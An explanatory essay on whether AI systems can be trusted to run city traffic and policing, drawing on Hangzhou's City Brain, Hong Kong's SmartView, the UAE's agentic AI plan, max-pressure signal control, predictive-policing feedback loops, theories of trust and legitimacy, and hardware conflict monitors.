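# Can an AI Be Trusted to Run a City's Traffic and Policing?

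## What autonomy over a city means and how much has been granted

City governments have used software to run parts of their traffic and policing for decades. Programs time traffic lights, read number plates, issue fines, compare faces in a crowd with photographs of wanted people and forecast where burglaries will happen. For most of that time, a person either wrote the rules in full beforehand or looked at the output before it had any effect. Two developments have reduced this human control. Since 2016 some cities, most of them in China, have joined separate tools into one platform, usually called a "city brain". And in 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its federal government work to AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions with software tools. Whether anyone should trust an AI with a city depends first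 on what the city has handed over, which is usually less than the announcements suggest.

### One junction and one police alert

U4SSC's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, a case study from a UN-backed programme on smart cities, describes adaptive signal control in Tongzhou, a district of Beijing. Cameras and detectors send live data to software, which works out how to divide the green time. In quiet hours it times each junction separately. As traffic builds up or thins out, it coordinates stretches of road so that a car at a steady speed meets one green light after another. At peak hours it coordinates the whole area and diverts some traffic around the edge. In adaptive signal control of this kind, nobody has to approve a new timing before it takes effect, even if a driver then waits perhaps eight seconds longer than she did the day before. If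 the timing is bad, a queue forms, and drivers and traffic engineers can see it within minutes.

Hong Kong police can use SmartView, their camera network, to look for a missing person. In an example from The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, a family gives the police a recent photograph of an elderly relative, and the software compares it in real time with the faces of people who walk past selected cameras. If a face is similar enough, the software alerts officers. Officers can also search old footage for a suspect's face. The police told Global Times, a Chinese state-run paper, that officers need a supervisor's approval before each use, that people review whatever the software flags, and that officers use other investigative methods before deciding on further action. So the alert goes to a person, who may send a patrol, which may stop someone in the street.

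If the software wrongly matches someone to a suspect's photograph, the innocent person whom the patrol stops will know about it and may complain. But when the software misses the real suspect, there is no alert or traffic queue to reveal the error, and quite possibly nobody ever learns that he walked past. Traffic control has hidden errors too, but far fewer.

### Four degrees of autonomy

Autonomy here means the degree to which a system's decisions take effect without a person approving them first. Four degrees are enough for most purposes. The examples in the table do not describe any particular city.

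| Degree | At the junction | With the police alert |
|---|---|---|
| The system advises | Software suggests a timing plan, and an engineer decides what to enter | Software shows a possible match, and an officer decides what it is worth |
| It acts once a person approves | Software prepares the plan, and an engineer presses a button to start it | Software drafts an order to a patrol, and a sergeant releases it |
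| It acts unless a person vetoes | The plan starts in two minutes unless an engineer stops it | The order goes out in thirty seconds unless a sergeant cancels it |
| It acts alone | The lamps change, and an engineer may read the log later | The patrol gets the order directly, and the sergeant finds out afterwards |

Degrees of autonomy apply to individual decisions. The same platform can decide on its own how long traffic lights stay green but only advise on where to send officers, so no single degree describes a whole city's system.

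The veto is useful only if a person has the time and information to use it. An engineer who watches several hundred junctions, each with new timings every few minutes, cannot examine every change, so a system that formally waits for her objection in practice acts alone. She still has the override, which is the authority to replace a decision or suspend the system.

Geray (2026), in *Autonomous cities and AI*, a guide for the same UN-backed programme, instead treats autonomy as a continuum from systems that people operate to systems that work independently within set limits. On this view, a signal on a fixed schedule is automated, while one that adapts to live congestion is autonomous. This distinction mostly agrees with the one based on approval, because an engineer approved the whole fixed schedule before it ran, whereas nobody has seen the adaptive timing before it reaches the street. Transport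 researchers have also tried to grade traffic signals in particular, as in *Quantifying Autonomy Levels of Traffic Signal Control Within Autonomous Traffic Systems* (2025).

Geray also distinguishes AI from autonomy, which announcements tend to blur together. A system can use a great deal of AI and have no autonomy if people make all the decisions, and a system that follows simple rules without AI can have some autonomy. A resident who hears that the city uses AI for policing therefore learns almost nothing about who or what has authority over her.

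### The powers inside "traffic and crime"

Control over a city's traffic and crime includes at least five powers: timing signals, detecting offences, directing patrols, identifying people and imposing penalties. A city can grant an AI any of these without the others.

Shanghai has given AI a good deal of the power to time traffic signals. Its traffic police run an AI model at 360 junctions, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). They also have an "electronic police" platform that collects and processes records of traffic offences across the city and at its airports and ports, according to a Shanghai Municipal Government procurement document. This is the power to detect offences, which need not lead to punishment. Nation Thailand's *Hangzhou debuts first AI traffic officer* (2025) reports that a robot on one road in Hangzhou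 has watched since December 2025 for riders without helmets, cars over the stop line and jaywalkers, and gives them a polite spoken reminder.

Directing patrols means telling officers where to go. Predictive policing software helps do this by forecasting where crime will occur or who will be involved. Identifying people means matching a face to a name or a number plate to an owner. Imposing penalties, which include more than fines, is the most serious of the five.

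A city can also link these powers. A camera detects a car over the line, a database identifies the owner, and a program sends the fine. If no person approves any of these steps, the city has granted three powers at the highest degree of autonomy, even though it may have announced only better cameras.

During the pandemic, some Chinese cities used software to restrict residents' movement automatically. Lin and Wang describe in *Urban management in authoritarian China* how Hangzhou linked its health code, a rating of each resident's infection risk, to the card that residents use on buses. A passenger whose card showed high risk could not ride. In Zhengzhou in 2022, officials who feared a run on a troubled bank switched the health codes of all its customers to red, which obliged them to stay at home. Mass protests followed. Although officials made that decision, the automatic system allowed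 a few of them to confine everyone on a list, so trusting such a system also requires trusting the people who control it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

To trust a system is to rely on it without checking each thing it does. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it does what people rely on it to do, whatever they believe about it. People can easily trust a system too little or too much. Drivers curse signals that work well, and an officer may have great faith in face-matching software that is often wrong. Warranted trust rests on evidence of trustworthiness and would fall if that evidence failed. If someone would go on trusting the system whatever the tests showed, their trust comes from habit, or perhaps from having no choice, and neither justifies giving the system more authority. The evidence also has to concern the particular power and degree of autonomy in question, so ten years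 of good traffic signal control is no reason to believe a facial recognition alert.

### Hangzhou's City Brain

Hangzhou, in eastern China, is the home of the technology company Alibaba and has the longest record with a platform of this kind. The city and the company developed City Brain from 2016 to deal with traffic jams. It takes live traffic information from cameras and commands the lights to turn red or green, according to Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020). Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* describes the lights at expressway entrances, where the system reads sensors, sets the signals and corrects itself every few minutes. This is direct control, and on these descriptions the system acts alone. (How much time it saves drivers is a matter for field trials.)

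Beyond its work on traffic lights, City Brain mostly advises officials by reporting information to them. Lin and Wang interviewed ten local officials and three scholars between 2020 and 2022 and traced how that information flows. A municipal data bureau gathers records from 101 departments and localities. City Brain analyses them and sends the results to officials, including a traffic team led by the police bureau. The team learns where roads are congested and how often accidents happen, and the police use this information to post officers where the city most needs them. If an elderly person who lives alone suddenly uses much less electricity, social workers get an alert and visit.

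A few functions go further and send messages without approval. After a crash, City Brain can automatically call out the police and emergency services within 20 seconds. When a suspect flees by car, it can trace the route in real time and put out a call. Officers still decide what to do when they arrive. Lin and Wang take these two claims from a 2017 article in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, so they are better read as what the city's supporters say City Brain can do than as measured performance.

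Numbers about City Brain need the same care. Lin and Wang write that before 2016 Hangzhou needed 150,000 traffic police on duty every day, which is implausible for one city. Beijing Review gives the same figure as the number of officers it would take to watch all of the city's traffic video around the clock. That version is much easier to believe, but it describes work that nobody did before, so it doesn't show how many officers City Brain replaced.

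Version 2.0 of the platform, from 2018, aimed to cover city management, health and tourism as well as traffic, as China Services Info's *Hangzhou launches upgraded City Brain system* (2019) reports. Two different versions have since been called 3.0. Alibaba's cloud business announced the first in June 2020, according to Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Intelligent platform helps Chinese cities go digital* (2020). Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) reports that the city launched its own on 31 March 2025 and that it uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. Zhu (2025), writing shortly afterwards, describes the city as announcing "plans to develop" version 3.0, so the launch looks more like the start of a programme than a finished system.

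Zhu says the aim is an "urban intelligent entity" that would perceive its environment, make autonomous decisions and act unprompted. The applications described are much more limited. A virtual police officer guides residents through paperwork such as household registration, and a chatbot gives advice on sleep. Another program monitors geological surveys and has issued 2,434 risk alerts across 1,743 projects. Neither account describes the language model having any power over traffic lights or patrols.

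### Hong Kong's two systems

Hong Kong has kept city management and crime apart, at least in its stated plans. In September 2026 its government proposed an "AI City Brain" that would combine data from roughly 30 public bodies, including weather models, landslide reports and underground sensor readings. During a storm it would forecast where floods are likely and recommend a response. The Standard (2026) reported that Chris Tang, the Secretary for Security, told legislators the AI would serve strictly as an analytical aid and that people would check whether its recommendations were practical and reasonable. The system would therefore have the advisory degree of autonomy. Its first phase, at HK$200 million, concerns bad weather much more than everyday traffic.

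Chan Kwok-ki, the Chief Secretary, was blunter about crime, telling reporters that the system is for traffic, landslides, floods and burst pipes, and absolutely not for monitoring individuals, catching thieves or investigating offences. am730's *施政報告2026｜建AI「城市大腦」 司長陳國基澄清* (2026) reports these remarks, and also that the first phase will take in data from the Transport Department's real-time signal system. Chan expects the lights to eventually adjust automatically and more flexibly. If that happens through City Brain, at least one of its functions will have moved from giving advice to acting almost alone. Chan also said that officials had studied Shanghai and Hangzhou, and that the system would take six to nine years to mature fully.

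Hong Kong's Transport Department is preparing its own traffic management platform to help officials and public transport operators plan for storms and large events. It will start with a pilot in the Aberdeen district in 2027, according to World Journal's *香港管控治理風險 AI城市大腦「香港仔」先試行 從極端天氣著手*.

The AI City Brain and the rules for AI agents are both at an early stage. Its task force first met on 4 December 2026 and wants a basic interface for severe weather before the 2027 typhoon season and a complete first phase in the first quarter of 2028, according to The Standard (2026). *AI risk working group convenes* (2026), a government notice from November, lists guidelines on managing AI agents among the measures officials still have to introduce.

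SmartView, by contrast, is running. The police launched the camera network in 2024 and began to add live facial recognition, which matches passers-by against a watchlist in real time, on 16 November 2026. The Standard and Global Times both report more than 10,000 cameras, while *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*, a story from the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, gives roughly 5,000. The lower number may be older, but none of the reports explains the difference. All three give the same plan for about 60,000 cameras by 2028. A police superintendent told The Standard that the force does not have the computing resources to run facial recognition on all the cameras at once.

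The police credit the cameras with a part in nearly 2,200 solved cases and more than 2,800 arrests. Those figures appeared as facial recognition went live, so they reflect little or nothing of its effect, and its accuracy is a separate matter for audits. By their own account, the police require officers to pass two internal tests before seeing footage, log every operation, and delete facial recognition data within 180 days.

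As far as the announcements show, only their stated purposes separate the two systems. City Brain will first be housed in an emergency centre inside the Security Bureau, which Tang heads. Tang also told legislators in 2025 that SmartView's AI would monitor crowds and read licence plates, and that it "will naturally be applied to people", The Straits Times reports. Nobody has proposed joining the two systems, but a later government might need little new equipment to do so. Residents who trust the present arrangement are relying on a promise about how the systems will be used.

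### The UAE's target

The most sweeping plan comes from the UAE Cabinet, which announced on 23 April 2026 that 50% of federal government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, on agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Taken literally, that means AI systems would act on their own across half of the federal government.

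The wording had softened by 25 November, when the Cabinet approved a strategy for a transition to models "supported by Agentic AI", according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). That could include an official drafting letters with an AI assistant. Whether AI assists officials or acts autonomously matters more than the percentage. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, said that 50% is achievable if it means services with AI assistance, but that questions of trust and accountability hold back full autonomy in complex areas. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* quotes Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge, as saying that agentic AI "does not replace people".

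The 50% remains a target. Officials showed early agents for public services at a government retreat, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. On 27 November the government named its first 17 technology partners, and Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, still describes the 50% as an ambition. The first phase covers services to citizens, residents, businesses and the general public (WAM, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework*, 2026), not traffic lights and patrols. But the framework assigns duties to every ministry, including the interior ministry, so later phases could reach policing.

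The UAE government says it will judge ministers partly by how fast they adopt the new systems. Lin and Wang found that department heads in Hangzhou who upload too little data to City Brain face criticism from the mayor and worse chances of promotion. These incentives give officials in both places good reason to switch a system on and less reason to report that it decides badly. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* also mentions "quality of implementation" as a measure and describes a phased introduction with continuous assessment, which is better than judging by speed alone. It is unclear whether outsiders will see those assessments. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* points to the lack of democratic checks and the limits on the press.

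### Has any city handed over both?

None of these governments has given one system full authority over both traffic and policing. Hangzhou comes closest, with one platform that sets traffic lights, calls officers to crashes, traces fleeing cars and informs the deployment of police. But the platform acts alone only in controlling signals and sending a few messages, while people run the policing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025) describes a platform, built by the city's police traffic department, that combines signal timing with incident response. The department also runs the offence cameras, so power in Shanghai is concentrated more in a department of officials than in a single piece of software.

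Governments often announce what their systems can do, but they seldom publish which decisions take effect without human approval. A city could therefore have given its systems more autonomy than Hangzhou has without saying so. This is most likely with traffic fines, because very few people are needed to turn a camera's record of an offence into a penalty notice.

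## The assumptions behind handing over traffic and crime

Software can make a city's decisions quickly and consistently, it can monitor every street at once, and the officials it would replace have a poor record. These are all better reasons to use it than the saving in staff.

A fixed signal plan suits the traffic that engineers expected when they wrote it. *PointQ model of an arterial network* (2015) simulates a main road that takes an extra 270 cars an hour from a nearby freeway. Under the fixed plan, an average of 200 vehicles stood in queues, and drivers took 650 seconds to get from the off-ramp to the on-ramp. When software adjusted the green times ten times in every signal cycle, the queues fell to 75 vehicles and the trip to 475 seconds. Engineers could not make adjustments that often at one junction, and a city may have several hundred.

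Software also applies the same formula at all hours and in every district, rich or poor. If the formula is wrong, the city can correct it everywhere in an afternoon, which it can't do with the habits of a police force.

Human decisions about policing aren't a neutral baseline either. Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) criticises patrol software but grants that human analysts have long allocated police using much the same data, in many cases with unequal or discriminatory results. A sergeant who sends patrols to wherever last month's arrests were can make the same mistakes as the software, and he leaves no code to inspect. Proof that the software is biased therefore isn't enough to show that the city should keep human analysts in charge of patrols.

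This is a good case, but it depends on five assumptions: officials can write down what they want as an objective, a quantity for the software to raise or lower; the data measure that quantity; errors come to light; somebody can undo them; and somebody remains both able and entitled to correct the system. Traffic signals satisfy most of these assumptions fairly well, though less completely than their designers' theorems suggest. Policing has trouble meeting each of them.

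### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control is the best-understood way of letting software control traffic lights. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1992 method for routing messages through radio networks, which two groups of engineers independently adapted to junctions. Pravin Varaiya's 2013 version became the standard.

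A phase is a set of movements that get a green light together. Every few seconds the controller computes a pressure for each phase and gives green to the phase with the highest:

P = Σ c(l,m) × [ x(l,m) − Σ r(m,p) × x(m,p) ]

Here x(l,m) is the number of cars on road l waiting to enter road m, and c(l,m) is the number that can cross during one step of green. The inner sum adds up the queues on road m, each weighted by r(m,p), the share of drivers who go on from road m to road p. The outer sum runs over all the movements in the phase.

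Suppose a main road has 20 cars queued and 5 beyond the junction, while a side road has 4 queued and none beyond. Everyone drives straight on, and ten cars can cross per step from either road. The main road's pressure is 10 × (20 − 5) = 150 and the side road's is 10 × (4 − 0) = 40, so the main road gets the green. If ten cars then cross, no new cars arrive, and the road beyond doesn't clear, the main road has 10 cars queued and 15 beyond. Its pressure falls to 10 × (10 − 15) = −50, so the side road gets the green. Subtracting the cars beyond the junction keeps the controller from sending more traffic into a road that is already filling up.

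The subtraction also explains why the method works for a whole network. Congestion can be measured by adding up the squares of all the queue lengths, which gives long queues more weight. Moving one car from the queue of 20 to the queue of 5 lowers that total by 28, while moving one car off the side road lowers it by only 6. By choosing the highest pressure, the controller gets roughly the largest reduction available. Varaiya proved that once queues grow long enough, the total falls on average from one step to the next, so the long-run average queue stays finite. This holds for any level of traffic below the most that any signal plan could handle, and the controller doesn't need to forecast demand.

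It also doesn't need data from the whole city. Each junction uses only the queues just before and just after it and the usual turning shares. The theorem therefore supports delegating to many small controllers at least as strongly as it supports delegating to one central controller. Al Asif and colleagues point out that the failure of a centralised system can disrupt coordination across large parts of a network.

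The proof assumes that a road can hold any number of cars, that each turning movement has its own queue, and that drivers' turning shares stay fixed. But roads fill up and block the junctions behind them, and drivers change routes. Engineers have addressed some of these problems with versions of the method that account for road length or the cars' positions. Al Asif and colleagues found no agreed way to choose among these versions. When they ran six of them on a simulated grid of 64 junctions, the interval between decisions significantly affected delay in every version, and the best interval differed between versions.

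The theorem also gives any one driver little assurance, because it guarantees only that the average queue is finite. If one driver waits on the side road while the main road keeps refilling, the side road's pressure stays at 10 and she may sit there for a very long time.

### The people at the kerb

Twelve pedestrians waiting at the corner to cross the main road can walk only when the side road has the green. The pressures would still be 150 and 40, even with 120 pedestrians, because x counts only cars.

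The omission has a practical source. *Ped-MP* (Xu, Bika and Levin, 2024) explains that detectors under the road count cars, but few junctions have anything that counts people on the pavement. The controller's goal was shaped by what the city could measure, so the number of queued cars became a proxy for how well people get around.

Xu and colleagues added a rule that the controller must open a crossing once it has stayed closed for a set time. They simulated a network of 24 junctions with four limits on that time. The pedestrian delays below are for traffic of 3,000 vehicles an hour.

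| Longest time a crossing may stay closed | Traffic the network can carry | Average pedestrian delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | about 3,000 vehicles an hour | about 20 seconds |
| 60 seconds | about 4,000 | about 35 seconds |
| 90 seconds | about 5,000 | about 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | about 5,750 | about 55 seconds |

With no limit, pedestrian delay rose well above all of these figures. The controller still meets its guarantee for vehicles under each limit, but the guarantee covers less traffic when the limit is short. The mathematics gives no basis for choosing one limit over another, and a person enters the limit as an input to the model.

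*A Max Pressure Algorithm for Traffic Signals Considering Pedestrian Queues* (Liu, Gayah and Levin, 2024) instead adds waiting pedestrians to the pressure itself. A crossing can pass far more people than a lane can pass cars, so pedestrians counted at full weight would take most of the green time. The paper therefore multiplies the pedestrian term by a number between 0 and 1. If 40 people can cross per step, a multiplier of 0.2 means the twelve pedestrians raise the side road's pressure from 40 to 136, and the main road keeps its green. With 0.3 they raise it to 184, and they get to cross. In the paper's simulations, this method gave lower total delay per person than either the original controller or the waiting limit. But a lone pedestrian adds at most 40, which is too little to get her a crossing on a busy evening, while a waiting limit guarantees her one.

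Engineers can draw up the table of settings, and they should be able to forbid waits so long that people give up and run across. Choosing among the remaining settings means deciding how long pedestrians should wait so that more cars get through, so a body that answers to both pedestrians and drivers should make that choice. In most cities, that is the elected council. The council should publish the limit and put it where the software cannot change it. If nobody chooses a limit, the supplier's default will apply.

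The same problem arises with highways. Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, give the example of a highway that saves the most travel time across a region but mainly benefits well-off suburban commuters, while burdening city residents who depend on buses. If the objective is total time saved, this highway counts as a success.

Still, the objective for traffic is reasonably easy to defend. Most people agree that shorter queues are better, and a city can address the main omissions, which are known, by adding limits and weights. The equivalent objective for policing is harder to defend. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses about the simplest one possible, which gives each district the same percentage of the police as it has of the crime. This counts a stabbing and a stolen bicycle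 equally unless somebody decides how many stolen bicycles equal a stabbing. It also leaves out the harm that police presence can do to residents. Lum and Isaac argue that this harm is considerable, since research has linked heavy police scrutiny to worse mental and physical health.

### Patrols that create their own evidence

Even if a city settles on that objective, it can measure crime only indirectly, through police records that depend on where officers went and who called them. Ensign and colleagues modeled what happens when software learns from the records of patrols it directed.

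They picture an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two districts, A and B. Each ball is a recorded crime. Every day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and its colour determines where the only patrol goes. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Officers record nothing in the district they did not visit. Suppose that both districts have exactly the same amount of crime and, to keep the arithmetic short, that a patrol always finds one offence wherever it goes. One possible run looks like this:

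| Day | Patrol goes to | Records in A | Records in B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | A | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 | A | 5 | 2 | 71% |

After five days, A has two and a half times as many records as B, though nothing about A's residents caused the difference. Such runs are common. The chance that the first three patrols all go to the same district is one half, compared with one quarter if each day's district were chosen by coin toss.

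If two districts have equal crime rates, their long-run shares of patrols settle at random values whose odds depend only on the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball for each district, every split is equally likely, so half of all cities would end up sending more than three quarters of their patrols to one of two identical districts. A longer history makes the outcome less random but no more accurate. The two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime had 609 and 379 incidents. If their true rates were equal, the urn model would keep sending about 62% of patrols to the first district indefinitely, and the data from those patrols would not correct the imbalance.

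Ensign and colleagues prove that when two districts have different crime rates, the one with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference. In their example, a patrol visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the first district and an 11% chance in the second. When the second district holds 60% of the records, it gets 60% of the patrols and, because of its slightly higher rate, supplies about 62% of the new records. Its share keeps rising slowly, although the correct share, in proportion to the crime rates, would be about 52%.

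This theorem is easy to oversell, because it describes an endless run. On the model's own equations, if both districts began with a hundred records, the city would typically have to log more than three trillion crimes before the second one drew 90% of the patrols. The loop works much faster where crime rates differ more, or where software discards old records, since each new patrol then counts for more. Real patrol software does discard them. In a simulation with Oakland's drug figures, in which each record had a 1% chance of disappearing per round, the patrols drifted to the busiest district entirely within 1,000 days. Matching the estimated drug use would have sent it 57% of them. (Ensign and colleagues report similar results without the forgetting.)

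### Oakland, and crimes that victims report

The Oakland figures come from Lum and Isaac, who wanted to know how far police records depart from actual crime. No complete list of crimes exists, so they estimated drug use across the city from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched Oakland's residents. Estimated use was fairly even, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

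Lum and Isaac then applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor of patrol software, to the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across races. This disparity arose without a feedback loop, because the algorithm reproduced the pattern of past arrests. To test for a feedback loop, they assumed that officers would observe 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the records. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted places rose further and further above those for other places.

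The simulation never put a patrol on a street, and the survey estimates place drug use at people's homes, which is not always where offences happen. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a page from Lum and Isaac's research group, answers that roughly 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates were wrong, since extra discoveries make any data set unrepresentative. That second answer is right about the mechanism, but the size of the effect still depends on the assumed 20%. Whether real patrols produce biased arrests is a matter for field trials, such as the randomised one by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*

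A better defense of patrol software is that a city could tolerate its errors on crimes reported mainly by victims. Drug possession is close to the worst case because the police learn of it mainly by looking. They learn of burglary and car theft mainly from victims, who call whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add such reports to the urn model. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight, then of two districts with rates of 10% and 11%, the second gets about 54% of the patrols instead of 100%. For Oakland's two busiest districts, the model gives one 60% of the patrols, where 57% is correct.

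However, these figures assume that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Lum and Isaac point out that reporting varies with how far people trust the police. If two districts have equal crime but residents of one are twice as likely to call, that district will get two thirds of the patrols when they are allocated by residents' reports alone, even without feedback. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's actual algorithm, it seemed to remain prone to runaway feedback even with many reports. So the reply is a good argument for restricting patrol software to crimes that victims usually report, but it doesn't show that the records measure crime.

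A correction also follows from the model. If 90% of patrols go to A, then A will produce 90% of the discoveries even when crime is equal. Discarding 90% of what patrols discover in A and 10% of what they discover in B removes this bias. Nine visits to A at 10% weight then count the same as one visit to B at 90%, so the remaining records reflect the true rates. The police can filter the data without looking inside the vendor's software. In simulation, the corrected urn appeared to settle on the right shares, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around them with a good deal of noise.

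Several conditions have to hold. Patrols' discoveries and residents' reports must both be proportional to the amount of crime; otherwise, Ensign and colleagues warn, the correction may not work. The police have to keep discoveries separate from residents' reports, because only discoveries need the filter. They also have to know each district's chance of getting a patrol, which can never be zero. A department that always sends its officers to the top-ranked area gets no discoveries from the others, and the filter can't replace that missing data. Finally, somebody must persuade the police to filter out most of the crimes they discover, or 82% in the 90-to-10 case with equal crime.

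### Seeing errors and undoing them

Traffic errors last when they cause no unusual queue for drivers to notice. One analysis that Al Asif and colleagues describe found that, on a small network where drivers pick the quickest route, subtracting the cars beyond the junction increased delays at one junction without reducing them at the other. Drivers there could not have known that their ordinary wait could be shorter. An engineer could find out by trying another controller for a few weeks.

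Errors in policing can look like success. If software sends patrols to the wrong district, they still make arrests, because most districts have some crime to find, and those arrests seem to confirm the forecast to a commander. The burglaries and drug deals that officers missed in the district they should have patrolled may leave no record. Only information gathered independently of the forecasts and patrols, such as a survey that asks residents about crimes they suffered, can expose the mistake. According to Lum and Isaac, the American national survey is little help in judging the bias of any one city's records.

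Undoing a timing plan takes a few keystrokes. Drivers can't recover the minutes they lost, but those were few and spread over many people. A collision can cause serious, permanent harm, so the software should never be allowed to break the rule against conflicting green lights to reduce delay.

Police errors are harder to reverse. In 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, to warn him against committing further crimes. He was one of about 400 people on a list that software had produced from arrest and location data. A city can delete a name from such a list, but it can't undo a visit that neighbours may have seen. A mistaken patrol also adds records that the next forecast uses, and the urn model has no step for removing them.

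### What would justify trust

To correct a system, people must be able to tell when it needs correcting, and theories of trust can help them do so. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) traces people's willingness to rely on another party, whether or not they can monitor it, to three perceived qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. A signal controller can have ability, but it has no goodwill towards pedestrians, so the questions about benevolence and integrity apply to the department that chose its settings.

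Lee and See adapted this kind of account to machines in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They ask about a system's performance, the process by which it works and the purpose its designers gave it. Their main concern is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. A traffic engineer's trust can become calibrated because she gets feedback every few minutes, but the police commander gets feedback that the patrols helped to create.

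*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) offers a test of whether trust is warranted. If someone secretly made the system worse, people's trust in it ought to fall. If a city switched to a signal controller that picked phases at random, everyone would know by the end of rush hour. But if it replaced the patrol forecast with one randomly chosen district and sent patrols there for a month, they would still make arrests, and the commander might notice nothing. If so, his trust in the forecast was never warranted, even if the original forecast was good.

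The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 lectures *A Question of Trust* that the aim should be better-placed trust rather than more trust, and that people need information they can check to place trust well. For patrol software, a victim survey or a comparison with districts that the police chose at random would provide such information, but arrest totals do not.

### The right to decide

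A system that passes every one of these tests may still lack the authority to run anything, because being good at a task does not entitle it to do that task. For example, a retired engineer who could time the traffic lights better than the city does is still not allowed to break into the control cabinet.

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) contains the best argument for judging an authority by its results. Roughly, Raz holds that an authority is legitimate over people when they act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Traffic lights fit this well, because every driver wants to get through the junction safely, nobody can arrange that alone, and almost any consistent rule is better than none. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), objects that knowing better does not, in general, give someone authority over others.

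Estlund's objection is stronger against policing than against traffic control. A driver stopped at a red light benefits from the system that stops her. But when police stop a man on a street they are patrolling because of a forecast, he bears a burden for other people's safety, and he can fairly ask who decided that he should. To answer him, the city would have to name an official who had legal power to adopt the system, give a reason that applies to him, and tell him where he can challenge the decision. Saying that the forecast is usually accurate would not answer his question.

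Language models have also been used to simulate the missing public voice. Yan and colleagues had them play residents of different communities in Chicago and Houston and vote on 27 combinations of bus fares, sales tax and fees for drivers. The winning policies broadly resembled those favoured by a conventional planning model, except that the simulated residents disliked taxes more. The researchers compared the results with that model, not with a vote by real residents, so the experiment offers little evidence of how well the simulation predicts opinion. Even a perfect prediction would not be consent, just as a council that cancelled an election because it already knew the result would lose its claim to govern.

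*Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes building public judgment into the system. Residents would spend several months deliberating online about what counts as reasonable treatment. A supervisory program would then check the AI's decisions against their standards and local law, and penalise departures. For instance, if a flood-response system tried to send diverted traffic through disadvantaged neighbourhoods, the program would flag the unequal burden and require changes. Mushkani would give such systems little autonomy at first and increase it only after further public engagement. The number of successful overrides by citizens would be one measure of whether the arrangement works.

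The scheme is right to put permission before power. But nobody has tried it yet, and it has the same problem as the urn. Officials would hear most from residents who already trust the city enough to spend months talking to it, and the people patrols stop most often may not be among them. Mushkani insists on including marginalised groups, but an accessible website won't be enough to bring them in.

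## What can be proved or tested before an AI is switched on

A city needs some evidence that a system is safe before giving it control, because public permission doesn't make it safe and suspending the software after a collision won't undo the collision. For traffic lights, engineers secured the most important guarantee decades ago with a device that works without any information about traffic.

### The conflict monitor

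The metal cabinet beside an American intersection contains a controller, which times the lights, and a conflict monitor, a separate piece of hardware that can overrule the controller. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from a regional council in the Kansas City area, describes a conflict monitor at every intersection.

The monitor reads the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps and compares the green lights with a fixed table of movements that may go at the same time. If two conflicting movements have a green light for more than a fraction of a second, the monitor disconnects the controller and makes the lights flash. *Part 4G Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, a chapter of the American federal manual, requires every signal to have an independent flasher. According to TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, lights in Texas should flash red in all directions after a malfunction,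 so each driver has to stop before crossing. The flashing continues until a technician repairs the fault.

This arrangement lets a city use a timing program that nobody can fully check. A junction with eight queues of up to 30 cars each has about 850 billion combinations of queue lengths, and the program could respond badly to any of them. The monitor checks only the lamps. If it watches 16 lamp circuits, there are 120 possible pairs, so a technician can put green on every forbidden pair in turn and confirm that the lights start flashing. WSDOT, Washington State's transport department, has a standard method for testing the monitor that comes with each cabinet. As long as a monitor that has passed keeps working, conflicting greens can't last for more than a moment, whether an engineer, a formula or a neural network set the timing.

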